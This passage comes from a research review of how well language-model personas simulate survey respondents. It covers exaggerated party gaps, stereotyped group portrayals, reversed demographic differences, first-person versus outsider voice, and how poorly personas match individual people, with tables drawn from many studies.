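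The simulations also produced false splits, which the researchers counted whenever real segments differed by at most 10 points but the simulated ones differed by at least 25. On the World Values Survey, this happened in 28% of cases with Sonnet's single answers and in 41% with Haiku's and the larger Llama's. For instance, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, while the simulated groups differed by 74 points.

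A small sample of real people would also produce some wrong segments and false splits. If five segments of 20 people all had the same evenly divided opinion, the highest and lowest would still differ by about 26 points on average. The study compared its small simulated samples with the full surveys rather than with human samples of the same size, so its rates probably overstate the error the models introduced. The 74-point split is too large to be explained by small samples alone.

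### Wider gaps and narrower groups

Over-determination can arise because the groups' averages move apart or because opinions within each group become more alike, and η² does not distinguish the two. Suppose two groups average 2.9 and 3.1 on a five-point scale, and both include people at every point on it. If a model answers 2.9 for everyone in the first group and 3.1 for everyone in the second, the gap between the averages stays the same, but group membership now explains 100% of the variance.

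Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the two changes separately. They used persona adoption, with prompts such as "You are a 45-year-old White man" followed by education, party and ideology. The table shows their results for a survey of 622 Americans, who answered 14 questions about climate, taxes and other policies. Each figure is the model's value divided by the human value, so 1 would be a match.

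| | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

Qwen's over-determination came mostly from exaggerating the gap between parties, since opinions within each party varied almost as much as in reality. GPT-6.1 Sol made the gap more than twice its real size and also lost about 83% of the variance within parties. Across all three surveys, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's.

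GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of these models, had the worst results, but the comparison is not quite fair. Its interface did not expose answer probabilities, so it answered all the questions for a persona in one call, while the other two models answered each question separately. Seeing its earlier answers may have made its later ones more consistent.

The last row of the table describes a further loss of variety. Many real people hold conservative views on taxes and liberal views on the climate, but the simulated people resembled party activists, who take the expected position on everything. On the same survey, adjusting each question's answers to match the human total still left correlations between unrelated issues at 1.5 times the human level for one open model and 2.4 times for the other.

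Researchers can lower these correlations by adding randomness, for example with a higher temperature, but this makes each persona's answers inconsistent and doesn't reproduce the stable differences between people. A Republican persona that supports a carbon tax in one call and opposes it in the next does not represent a Republican who supports the tax. Real people mostly gave similar answers when asked the same questions ten days later. When Bang and colleagues applied the usual remedies to Qwen, the consistency of its personas fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level.

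They instead give each persona lasting differences from its party. For example, a prompt might say that the person is somewhat more liberal on taxes than most people with the same general politics. Personas with little interest in politics have such differences more often. They also adjusted the answers to match real totals within each party. Among methods compared at the same level of consistency, theirs reproduced the correlations between answers most accurately for both open models on all three surveys, but its errors were still larger than those between two samples of real people.

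### Exaggeration when the model describes a party

Models can caricature a group without speaking as one of its members, as the third-person prompts in *When Synthetic Users Fail* indicate. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to place each US party, rather than an individual, on a scale. One question from the American National Election Studies runs from 1 for a government health insurance plan to 7 for private insurance. Real Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on this scale, and the models had to place "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party" on it.

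The researchers tested whether the models start from a real difference and enlarge it. They took this idea from research on human stereotypes, which finds that people give too much weight to whatever distinguishes a group from another. Red hair, for example, comes to mind for the Irish because it is rarer elsewhere, although only about 10% of them have it. For Republicans, the formula is

predicted average = real average + γ × (Republican average − Democratic average)

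If γ is 0, the prediction is correct. A positive γ moves the predicted Republican average further from the Democratic average. For example, if Democrats average 3 and Republicans average 4, a γ of 0.5 gives a prediction of 4.5 for Republicans.

| Who placed the parties | Average γ over ten questions |
|---|---|
| People | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 |
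| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 |

All six models exaggerated more than the human respondents who answered the same question about the parties. The values varied widely between questions, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, and the difference between people and Llama 3 8B could easily be due to chance.

A more basic problem with the benchmark is that "the Republican Party" may mean its politicians and platform, which could well be further right than the average person who identifies as a Republican. Some of the apparent exaggeration may therefore be an accurate description of those politicians and that platform. The comparison with human predictors avoids this problem because they placed the parties too, although they may have understood the question differently from the models. Asking the models what percentage of Republican voters favour private insurance would have been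 a cleaner test.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried to reduce the stereotyping with prompts. They warned the model about the bias, asked it to give reasons, or explained the bias and asked it to revise its answer. They scored these prompts with a different measure, which is high when a model strongly associates a party with an answer that few of its members give. For GPT-4, the score on the political questions fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 for the real survey answers. The best prompt differed between models and questionnaires, and the warning worsened Llama 3 8B's score on the political questions.

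People can misjudge other groups more than a model does. In an experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans gave their own views on buying environmentally friendly products and estimated those of a typical member of the other party. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by 1.49 standard deviations, enough to mistake moderate support for opposition. Republicans' estimates of Democrats' views were off by only 0.24 standard deviations. A chatbot playing a Republican was much more accurate than the Democrats' own beliefs. A model's caricature can therefore improve on what its user already thinks, which is a reasonable standard for a conversation but too low for a survey.

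### Democrats and their books

Meister and colleagues found a stereotype on a less obviously political subject, reading: models simulating "a group of Democrats" overstated Democrats' interest in books in general. The real differences between the parties included preferences for particular books. Republicans were more interested than Democrats in *Washington's Crossing*, a history of a campaign in the American Revolutionary War, and Democrats were more interested in Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*.

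| Likelihood of reading the book | Real Democrats | Simulated Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 33% | 13% |
| Very likely | 12% | 25% |

These figures are averages over 235 books and five models. The simulated group still gave a range of answers rather than collapsing onto the majority answer, but the whole range had moved towards enthusiasm, as if the typical Democrat were a keen reader.

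The error became much smaller when the prompt included the group's real percentages for five similar books. This suggests that the models were relying on a general image of Democrats because they had nothing more specific to use. A researcher with even a little real data from the group can therefore easily reduce the stereotyping by adding that data to the prompt.

### Differences in the wrong direction

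Explained variance doesn't depend on which group is more in favour. If a simulation swapped the two groups in the opening example, with 45% of group A and 55% of group B in favour, the national total would still be 50% and membership would still explain 1% of the variance. The simulation would pass both checks even though it had the groups the wrong way round.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found many errors of this kind when simulating South Koreans. They told GPT-6 Sol that it was a South Korean citizen and gave it one of 640 profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. The personas chose between two positions on eight policy questions, four about the environment and four about the country's low birth rate. They compared the personas' answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 people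 each.

Real groups differed in 110 comparisons, such as men and women on whether to put the environment before economic growth. The personas got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in ten. Many of the real differences were small and could have been sampling noise in the surveys, but the personas did no better on the 39 differences larger than 5 points, getting 14 right and reversing 19. Five other models each got between 29 and 51 of the 110 right.

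Three of the questions illustrate how the errors can combine:

| Question and groups | Real respondents | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer flexible work to higher parental-leave pay: men / women | 53% / 69% | 99% / 100% |
| Prefer tax breaks to cash for families: men / women | 57% / 56% | 19% / 3% |
| Prefer renewable energy to recycling technology: least / most educated | 64% / 50% | 3% / 24% |

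On flexible work, nearly all the personas agreed, so a real difference between men and women disappeared, which is flattening without caricature. On tax breaks, real men and women agreed, but the male and female personas differed. On climate technology, the personas reversed the effect of education and widened the gap from 14 points to 21.

The personas also varied too little within groups. Jang, Min and colleagues repeated three of the environmental questions in their original form, in which respondents pick a first and a second choice from eight or nine options. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, even though their life stories differed, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics.

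Other evidence on direction is more favourable. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated respondents' answers predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four demographic divisions it examined, although the simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did. But according to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), Bisbee and colleagues reported as early as 2024 that synthetic answers could come close to survey averages while the associations between people's characteristics and their answers differed from the real ones and sometimes had the opposite sign.

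The Korean study found an exception in a further experiment, in which the same six models answered as 498 real participants in a 2017 poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Unlike the earlier profiles, these included the person's party. Where real groups differed by more than 5 points, the models put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. They still misjudged the level of support within groups by 10 to 32 points on average.

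Jang, Min and colleagues changed both the groups and the subject at once, so either party or the subject may have made the difference. Nuclear power is a long-running dispute in which the sides are well known, whereas few people could guess whether men or women are more likely to prefer tax breaks to child allowances. Either way, models would exaggerate differences that people often write about and have little information about others. This would fit the studies of American politics, where models usually identify which party is on which side but overstate the distance between them.

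### Groups that look too similar

Models can also understate differences between groups, even on contested American questions. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave models eight of a real respondent's earlier survey answers, with or without their demographic profile, and scored the probabilities the models assigned to every possible answer to a new question. They used a Pew survey on economic inequality and the American sample of an international survey on national identity and citizenship. With these richer prompts, the models made groups look more alike than they were. The models kept differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were worst for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

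The models still relied on demographic labels even though they produced smaller gaps between groups. The researchers tested this by keeping each respondent's earlier answers but replacing the profile with that of a randomly chosen person. If the models had drawn mainly on the earlier answers, group differences should have followed the respondents' real groups. Instead, more differences appeared when the researchers sorted the models' answers by the profile in the prompt than by the respondents' real groups. A model can therefore follow a demographic label too closely and still underestimate how much groups differ.

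These results are hard to reconcile fully with those of Chen, Zhu and Zheng. Scoring whole distributions does not explain the difference on its own, because their distribution prompt also produced over-determination. The eight earlier answers may have pulled the predictions away from the typical group member. The measures also differ. Wang, Shan and Ku compared the sizes of gaps between groups, while η² can rise without those gaps growing if the answers within each group become more alike.

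## Speaking as a member of a group or as an outsider describing it

A model answering as a persona uses the first person, so its answers read like testimony. Readers know that "Blind people often worry about crossing the road" is a generalisation and might be wrong, but "I worry about crossing the road" sounds like a report of personal experience. If adopting a persona gives the model an insider's voice, its answers should be closer to what members of a group say about themselves than to what other people imagine they would say.

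### Members, imitators and models

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson made this comparison in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). For each of 16 identities, they recruited 100 members to answer as themselves and 100 outsiders to imitate a member, 3,200 participants in all, from the United States. The identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, generation and disability. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) wrote 100 answers for each identity when told to "Speak from the perspective of" such a person "living in America".

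One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two more were about opinions on the political issues, such as immigration or gun regulation, on which the groups differed most in survey data. For race and gender, there were also annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive. All answers were free text.

The researchers removed phrases such as "as a woman" and then measured whether each model's answers were closer to those of group members or to those of outsiders imitating them. They used six measures, based on the words, embeddings of the text, and a five-point rating of each answer. With four models, this gives 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders'.

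| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models were also closer to outsiders in more than half the comparisons for members of Generation Z (27) and women (26). This effect did not appear on the annotation tasks, where identity made little difference to the answers.

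When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, for example, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Someone imitating a visually impaired person may feel obliged to bring up the impairment, though a visually impaired person with views on immigration probably has other things to say about it.

The models' answers were also less diverse than the members' on almost every measure. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote complaints that others ignored their pronouns, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. Real non-binary participants described more complicated situations, such as using both "he" and "they".

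These results are weaker evidence against personas in general than they first appear. On the question about life in America, the personas' answers were consistently closer to outsiders' answers for only three of the 16 identities. The six measures also score the same texts, so the 24 comparisons amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests. In many cases, members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly. They differed most clearly for identities such as Black people and Black women, which are not in the table.

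Some of the human answers may also have come from a chatbot. One of the researchers read the answers for four identities and judged that 6 of the 100 people imitating non-binary people had probably used one, compared with 2 of the 100 non-binary participants. For women, the figures were 8 and 0. Wang and colleagues kept these answers, which would make the outsiders look more like the models, especially on the measures that use only the closest human answer. For men and millennials, more members than imitators seemed to have used a chatbot, so the bias would not always favour the same conclusion. A few such answers are unlikely to explain a result of 23 out of 24.

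### Labels in the training text

Wang and colleagues argue that the answers resemble those of outsiders because of how identity appears in training text. Most writing does not state its author's race, gender or disability. A blind person's post about immigration is in the training data, but nothing connects it to the word "blind". When the word does appear, the text is often about blind people, and its author may well be sighted. A model that receives only the label therefore draws on what people write about the group, whether or not they belong to it.

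The researchers suggest that the effect should be strongest for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans seldom remark on being White because they tend to see it as the norm, while people of other races may have reason to mention their race. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are often discussed by others. This fits the three identities in the table, but the researchers proposed it as a hypothesis and did not count who had written the relevant text. A direct test would estimate how much of the text containing each label came from members, and check whether that share predicts how much a persona sounds like an outsider.

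One of the small open models was fine-tuned on data from which its developer had removed moralising replies. It showed the same pattern, so the caution that companies train into their chatbots is probably not the main cause.

If labels are the problem, names might work better, because a name often appears in a text as its author's. Wang and colleagues tried eight names, including Darnell Pierre and Emily Miller, with two each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The models' answers were often closer to those of real Black men and Black women with names than with labels, though there were exceptions, such as Black men in Llama 2. Names helped less for White men and White women. This result fits the explanation poorly, because the label "a White person" had produced some of the most outsider-like answers, which left names plenty of room to improve on it.

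The label and name prompts also gave the instruction differently. The label prompt began "Speak from the perspective of", while the name prompt was "You are Darnell Pierre. Speak exactly like you are Darnell Pierre." In a separate check on one identity and one question, switching between two such openings noticeably changed GPT-3.5's answers, had a smaller effect on Llama 2, and made little difference to the other two models. Some of the improvement could therefore come from this difference in wording, although Lutz and colleagues also found less stereotyping with names when they kept the rest of the prompt the same.

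### How well people do the same task

In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments to test the common assumption that people understand someone better when they imagine themselves in that person's place. Some participants only made predictions about another person. Others also had to adopt that person's perspective, "putting yourself into the other person's shoes as if you were that person". Psychologists call this perspective taking, but it is closer to persona adoption, because the participants imagine being the other person. A perspective-taking prompt asks a model only to predict, so it is more like the control condition.

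Instructing participants to imagine being the other person did not improve their accuracy, although 68% of respondents in a survey beforehand had expected it to. In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions from their faces or posture, distinguished real smiles from fake ones, or tried to detect lies. Those who imagined being the other person took longer and were less accurate by 0.26 standard deviations on average. Few of the individual experiments gave a significant result, and one gave a significant result in the opposite direction, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction doesn't help than that it reduces accuracy. In the next nine, participants mostly predicted the preferences and opinions of partners or of strangers they had just met, and the instruction increased their errors by 0.16 standard deviations.

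The instruction did make people less egocentric. When a character in a story did not know someone had moved her violin, participants who imagined being her were less likely to expect her to look in its new location. But relying less on one's own view improves accuracy only if people replace that view with something better. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by assuming that their own were the same. In Eyal and colleagues' final experiment, talking to the other person improved accuracy, but imagining that person's perspective did not.

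These findings show that an instruction to imagine being someone can change the answers without adding any information about that person. Similarly, "You are a conservative" gives a model no more information about conservatives than "What would a conservative say?" The findings do not show that adopting a persona makes models less accurate, because a model, unlike a person, has no ego to set aside.

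Members of a group may have an inaccurate picture of it. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked 2,212 Americans to complete a questionnaire on five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Participants answered some parts as themselves and others as a typical liberal or conservative.

The predicted differences were in the right direction. Liberals do care more about harm and fairness, and conservatives care more about the other three. But the average predicted gap between the two groups was 1.41 points on six-point scales, while the actual gap was 0.57. The predicted gap was even larger than the 0.98-point gap between people who described themselves as strongly liberal and strongly conservative.

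Members exaggerated their own side too. On average, liberals overestimated other liberals' concern for harm and fairness by 0.40 standard deviations. Conservatives, as outsiders, were more accurate, underestimating liberals' concern by only 0.08 on average, partly because some of their errors cancelled out.

Part of the exaggeration may come from the word "typical", which can suggest a loyal partisan instead of an average member. Even so, the result helps to explain why surveys need members. They are useful because each can report their own opinion and the researcher can count the reports, not because they have special insight into what their group thinks. A simulated respondent has no opinion of its own to report, so imitating an insider's manner does not give it this advantage.

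### Which outsider a persona resembles

In the environmental survey in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Democrats misjudged Republicans far more than Republicans misjudged Democrats. Participants answered six questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers also asked GPT-4o the same questions, using a prompt that began "You are an american consumer who identifies as" a Democrat or a Republican, and calculated its average answer from its token probabilities.

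| | Republicans' attitudes | Democrats' attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own answers | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Estimate by the other party | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| GPT-4o speaking as a member | 3.08 | 4.58 |

The Republican persona understated Republicans' environmental concern, but by less than half as much as real Democrats did. The Democratic persona overstated Democrats' concern, while real Republicans slightly underestimated it.

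The personas therefore made both parties more extreme rather than simply repeating what each party believes about the other. The real gap between the parties was 0.42 points, but the gap between the personas was about 1.5. This is closer to Graham and colleagues' finding that people across the political spectrum shared the same exaggerated picture of both sides.

Participants then talked for ten minutes with the persona from the other party, and their estimates became 0.39 points more accurate on average. The gain was larger for Democrats, whose initial estimates were further off. This part of the study had no control group, but the result is consistent with the finding that conversation helps when it provides new information.

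### Personas judging their own side

Insiders also have feelings about their own group and its rivals, and these can change. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compares how these feelings change in personas and in people. The human data came from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters read balanced policy briefings, discussed them in groups and questioned experts. The voters answered the same questions before and after the event, including five that asked how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, with statements about people who disagreed with them, such as "They just don't know enough."

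The researchers gave five models a persona for each voter, or for 100 of them, and asked the questions with and without the briefings. Real participants' average agreement fell by 0.21 points. It rose by 0.50 for GPT-5.1's personas and fell by 1.36 for those of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Wali and Tayyab ran a control experiment with only the 326 Democratic and Republican personas, replacing "they" with the name of a party. The table shows how the average answer changed after the briefings.

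| Party named in the statements | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The opposing party | +0.24 | −0.34 |
| The persona's own party | −1.09 | +0.42 |

Since four of the five statements are critical, a positive number generally means a harsher view. GPT-5.1's personas became harsher towards their opponents and kinder towards their own party, whereas Gemini's did the reverse. Wali and Tayyab argue that both models follow a stereotype of the persona rather than reasoning about the briefing. They interpret Gemini's result as favouritism towards the persona's own party, which is hard to accept because Gemini's personas agreed more with criticism of their own side.

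It is also unclear how far each number is from human behaviour. The real participants never answered the versions that named a party, so there is no data on how they would have judged their own party. They also met and talked to their opponents, while the personas only read. Adding a simulated group discussion reduced GPT-5.1's increase on the original questions from 0.50 to 0.17.

The fifth statement says that the other side has good reasons for its views, so agreeing with it is generous to that side. The published averages do not reverse its score. Reversing it changes the average shift among people from −0.21 to −0.62, and among Gemini's personas from −1.36 to −1.31. Gemini's personas then shifted about twice as much as people did, rather than more than six times as much. GPT-5.1 still shifted in the wrong direction.

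A further experiment gives a better reason to doubt that the personas were responding as members would. The researchers replaced the policy briefings with articles on subjects such as the history of pasta and the rules of chess. Both models' personas still became less critical of their opponents, by 0.75 points. These subjects have no obvious bearing on a Republican's opinion of Democrats, so part of any change after a real briefing may come from having extra text in the prompt.

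### The argument that a persona is an outsider's prediction

The explanation based on training text leads to a more general argument against treating personas as insiders:

1. A short persona prompt gives the model a label and no other information about the group.
2. What the model associates with that label comes mainly from outsiders' writing about the group.
3. Changing the reply from "they" to "I" does not change where the information comes from.

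If all three are true, the persona's answer is an outsider's prediction written in the first person. It deserves no more trust than the same model's third-person answer, although it sounds more authoritative.

The first premise is true of "You are a blind person" but not of every persona. Some prompts include long backstories or a real person's earlier answers, which can supply a member's own words. The argument therefore applies to demographic labels and weakens as the prompt includes more evidence from actual members.

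The second premise is too strong as a claim about all groups, because training text also contains members' own words. Blind people write memoirs, blogs and forum posts, and many of them say that they are blind. A model can also pick up clues to an author's identity from names, places or dialect without any label. The mixed results across the 16 identities give no reason to think that outsiders' words dominate for every group.

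But members' own words can still give a model a distorted picture of the group, because people usually mention their identity when it is relevant to what they are saying. Someone who writes "as a blind person" is more likely to be discussing screen readers or discrimination than immigration. Even if members had written every sentence containing the word "blind", a model could still learn that blind people constantly talk about blindness. The odd remark about crowds at the border could come from this selection of topics as easily as from sighted authors.

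The third premise is the least tested. First-person text about being blind is more likely than third-person text to have a blind author, so telling the model to say "I" could lead it towards members' writing. Argyle and colleagues wrote their backstories in the first person, and Lutz and colleagues found that an interview format, which also has the persona speak first, reduced stereotyping. But changing only "you" to "she" had little effect on demographic portrayals. Wang and colleagues compared personas with human imitators but not with the same models' third-person descriptions of each group, so their results cannot show whether speaking as a member brought the models closer to real members.

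An outsider with good information can predict a group's opinions accurately. Meister and colleagues found that the best models estimated group opinion better than ordinary people did, and the Republican persona was closer to real Republicans than Democrats' guesses were. Outsiders can also make different mistakes from one another, as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did when they erred in opposite directions, even though their developers probably trained them on much of the same public text. Calling a persona an outsider's prediction identifies where its information comes from, but researchers still have to compare its answers with real ones to find out how accurate it is.

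Who is speaking also matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, people have long spoken for disabled people instead of asking them. For example, researchers have blindfolded sighted participants to study blindness. In debates about autism, parents and carers have often argued for medical treatment, while autistic people's preference for accommodation and less stigma has received less attention. If a model learned about autism mainly from parents and clinicians, it could repeat their priorities when answering as an autistic person, and the word "I" would make those priorities seem like an autistic person's own.

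## Simulated survey respondents: individuals, richer personas and validation

Many uses of a survey depend on individual respondents' answers, which group percentages don't show. Suppose half of a town's residents drive to work and half oppose a new road toll. Those figures would be the same whether every driver opposed the toll or only half of them did. To tell the difference, a researcher needs both answers from each person, which separate distribution prompts for the two questions can't provide. A persona can answer both questions, but its answers may not resemble those of any particular person.

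### Personas compared with the people they describe

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès built 14,000 personas, each from one participant in the European Social Survey, using 500 people from each of 28 countries. They compared the personas' answers with the participants' own. Each persona listed 31 facts from the participant's survey record: country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and ratings of 21 personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. The prompt began "You are role-playing as a consumer with these attributes". Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion, each in a separate call.

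The researchers also fitted a regression to other participants' real answers to estimate the typical answer for each profile, which is the average answer of people with the same 31 characteristics. The table shows averages over the 15 questions. The last two rows use a scale on which the variance of people's answers is 1.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
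| Correlation with the participant's own answer | | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Variance that the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance that the persona leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

The personas' answers followed the typical answer more closely than real people's answers did, but agreed only weakly with the participants' own answers. A model with no information about individuals beyond the typical answer would do almost as well. The correlation between its answers and the participants' would be roughly its correlation with the typical answer multiplied by the typical answer's correlation with the participants' answers. Averaged over the questions, this product is 0.26 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, compared with actual correlations of 0.28 and 0.26.

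The variance figures support the same conclusion. The 31 facts explain only about 19% of the variation in people's answers, because people who share a profile still disagree. In the models' answers, the persona explains 3.2 times as much variance for Gemini and 2.4 times as much for GPT-5-mini, leaving far less unexplained.

This is how predictions behave. Suppose a hundred women share a profile, and their answers to a question about trust range from 1 to 9 with an average of 5. Guessing 5 for each woman gives the smallest average squared error, but a sample made of those guesses would have none of the variation in the women's answers. The personas' answers look more like the hundred guesses than like a sample of individuals, even though the prompt asked the model to play an individual. The study had no third-person condition, so it doesn't show that persona adoption caused this. In *When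 Synthetic Users Fail*, third-person prompts also produced over-determination.

However, the models often got the typical answer wrong. Their average answers were off by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Asked about their interest in politics, 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's said they were "quite interested", compared with 33% of people. Only about one persona in a thousand was not at all interested, compared with one person in five. Because of these errors, Gemini's answers were slightly further from the typical answer than people's were, and GPT-5-mini's were only slightly closer. The models' answers were clearly closer only after Suchecki and Florès subtracted each question's average error, which a researcher could not do without real answers.

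The models also relied on different facts than people did. For personal responsibility for climate change, the persona's rating of caring for nature accounted for 54% of the explained variance in Gemini's answers and 62% in GPT-5-mini's. For people, that rating accounted for 25%, and their country was a better predictor. In general, the models gave most weight to whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question. This may be partly because the prompt always put the personal values last, just before the question.

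Removing the three most influential facts for each question made GPT-5-mini's answers more uniform, raising the most common answer's share from 45% to 55%. A persona's single answer gives no sign that facts are missing, whereas a person who had to guess with less information might express some doubt.

Random variation between calls doesn't explain the main result. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as each of 1,000 personas, the variation between its answers was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the persona doesn't explain. Errors in the human answers don't explain the result either, unless more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer is noise. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, but the result doesn't favour that product. A more serious limitation is that both models are inexpensive and answered in English for all 28 countries.

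### Whether more detail brings the person back

Thirty-one facts may be too few to identify a person's opinions. Digital twins, which use an individual's past answers or interviews, test this. *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng and colleagues, 2026), as reported by Suchecki and Florès, covered 19 preregistered studies. Its twins drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions, but their answers correlated with that person's at only about 0.20 on average. Their accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins built from demographics alone.

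Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues that used in-depth interviews to simulate 1,000 people. The simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves at reproducing their answers to the General Social Survey. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time after two weeks, that score means the simulations matched 68% of the answers. Accuracy also includes matches on answers that nearly everyone shares. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a simulation that always answers "agree" is right 80% of the time without distinguishing one person from another. Those constant answers would not improve a correlation. Still, the interviews worked better than demographics alone, so a conversation may contain useful information that hundreds of multiple-choice answers lack.

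Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated the effect on individuals from the effect on totals in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They used a long-running panel of Dutch households, gave models participants' answers from before 2023, and tested them on answers from 2023 onwards. In one task, the earlier answers came from one-off surveys and the targets from the panel's regular questionnaire, so a model could not copy an earlier answer to the same question. The table gives GPT-5.4's results for 500 people on that task. The distance is zero when the simulated and real distributions are identical.

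| Information in the prompt | Answers that matched the person's | Distance from the real distributions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of past answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the most relevant past answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

All this information raised the match rate by about five percentage points. The distributions improved much more, but comparing them with the first row exaggerates the improvement. In that row, the prompt contained no information about the person, so the model received the same prompt 500 times and its answers concentrated on one option. The fall from 0.375 to 0.306 is a fairer measure of what past answers add to demographics.

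The richer personas also failed to reproduce types of respondent. Jia and colleagues grouped the participants by similarity of answers, did the same for the personas, and checked whether the two groupings put the same people together. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored between 0 and about 0.01, and the other scored 0.13. Individual predictions were best for people with common patterns of answers and for questions on which people varied little, where a researcher has least need for a simulated individual.

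The relevance of the details in a persona may matter more than their number. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, review earlier work in which a person's three most relevant past opinions were as useful as their demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined. In another study they cite, irrelevant details such as a favourite colour reduced accuracy on factual tasks by up to 30 percentage points. They expect personas to help most on questions where people disagree, because a model's default answer already tends to match the majority. This is compatible with the Dutch results, since personas can improve accuracy most on these questions even if accuracy is highest where people agree.

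Companies often have behavioural data about their customers and want to build personas from it. Across the five surveys in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, however, such personas were rarely more accurate than a single demographic trait. One reason is that the model had to guess each person's demographics from their behaviour, and it sometimes put a woman's shopping history into the sample of men. Sorting the personas by their true demographics usually made the simulation more accurate.

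Answers from the target survey itself worked better. Personas built from answers to 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey predicted the rest more accurately than the single trait did in all three random splits of the questions. Their average total variation distances were 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, against 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the single trait. The gain was modest, and few researchers would have such data before running a survey. The result concerns accuracy about groups, since each persona gave percentages and the study did not score individuals.

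Longer reasoning has not helped much either. A September 2026 Pew Research Center report, which Suchecki and Florès cite, found similar rates of matching answers at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

### Correct totals with the wrong respondents

A simulated sample can be useful even if no persona matches its original, as long as the sample contains the same variety of people. Correct totals for each question do not show that it does. In the toll example, suppose every driver opposes the toll and everyone else supports it. A simulation that swapped the two groups' opinions would have the right total for both questions, but none of its respondents would match anyone in the town.

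Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure for this problem. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a point, and find the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. The respondent coverage gap is

gap = d₉₅(real people to simulated people) / d₉₅(real people to other real people)

where d₉₅ is the distance within which 95% of the real respondents have their nearest neighbour. A second sample of real people would score 1. Higher scores mean that some real people have no close counterpart in the simulation.

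Six language models answered questions from the American parts of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Study, one question at a time. They saw up to three of the same persona's earlier answers. The comparison samples came from statistical models fitted to the real data.

| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model that includes correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
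| Random answers in the right proportions, with each question separate | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, after correcting their totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

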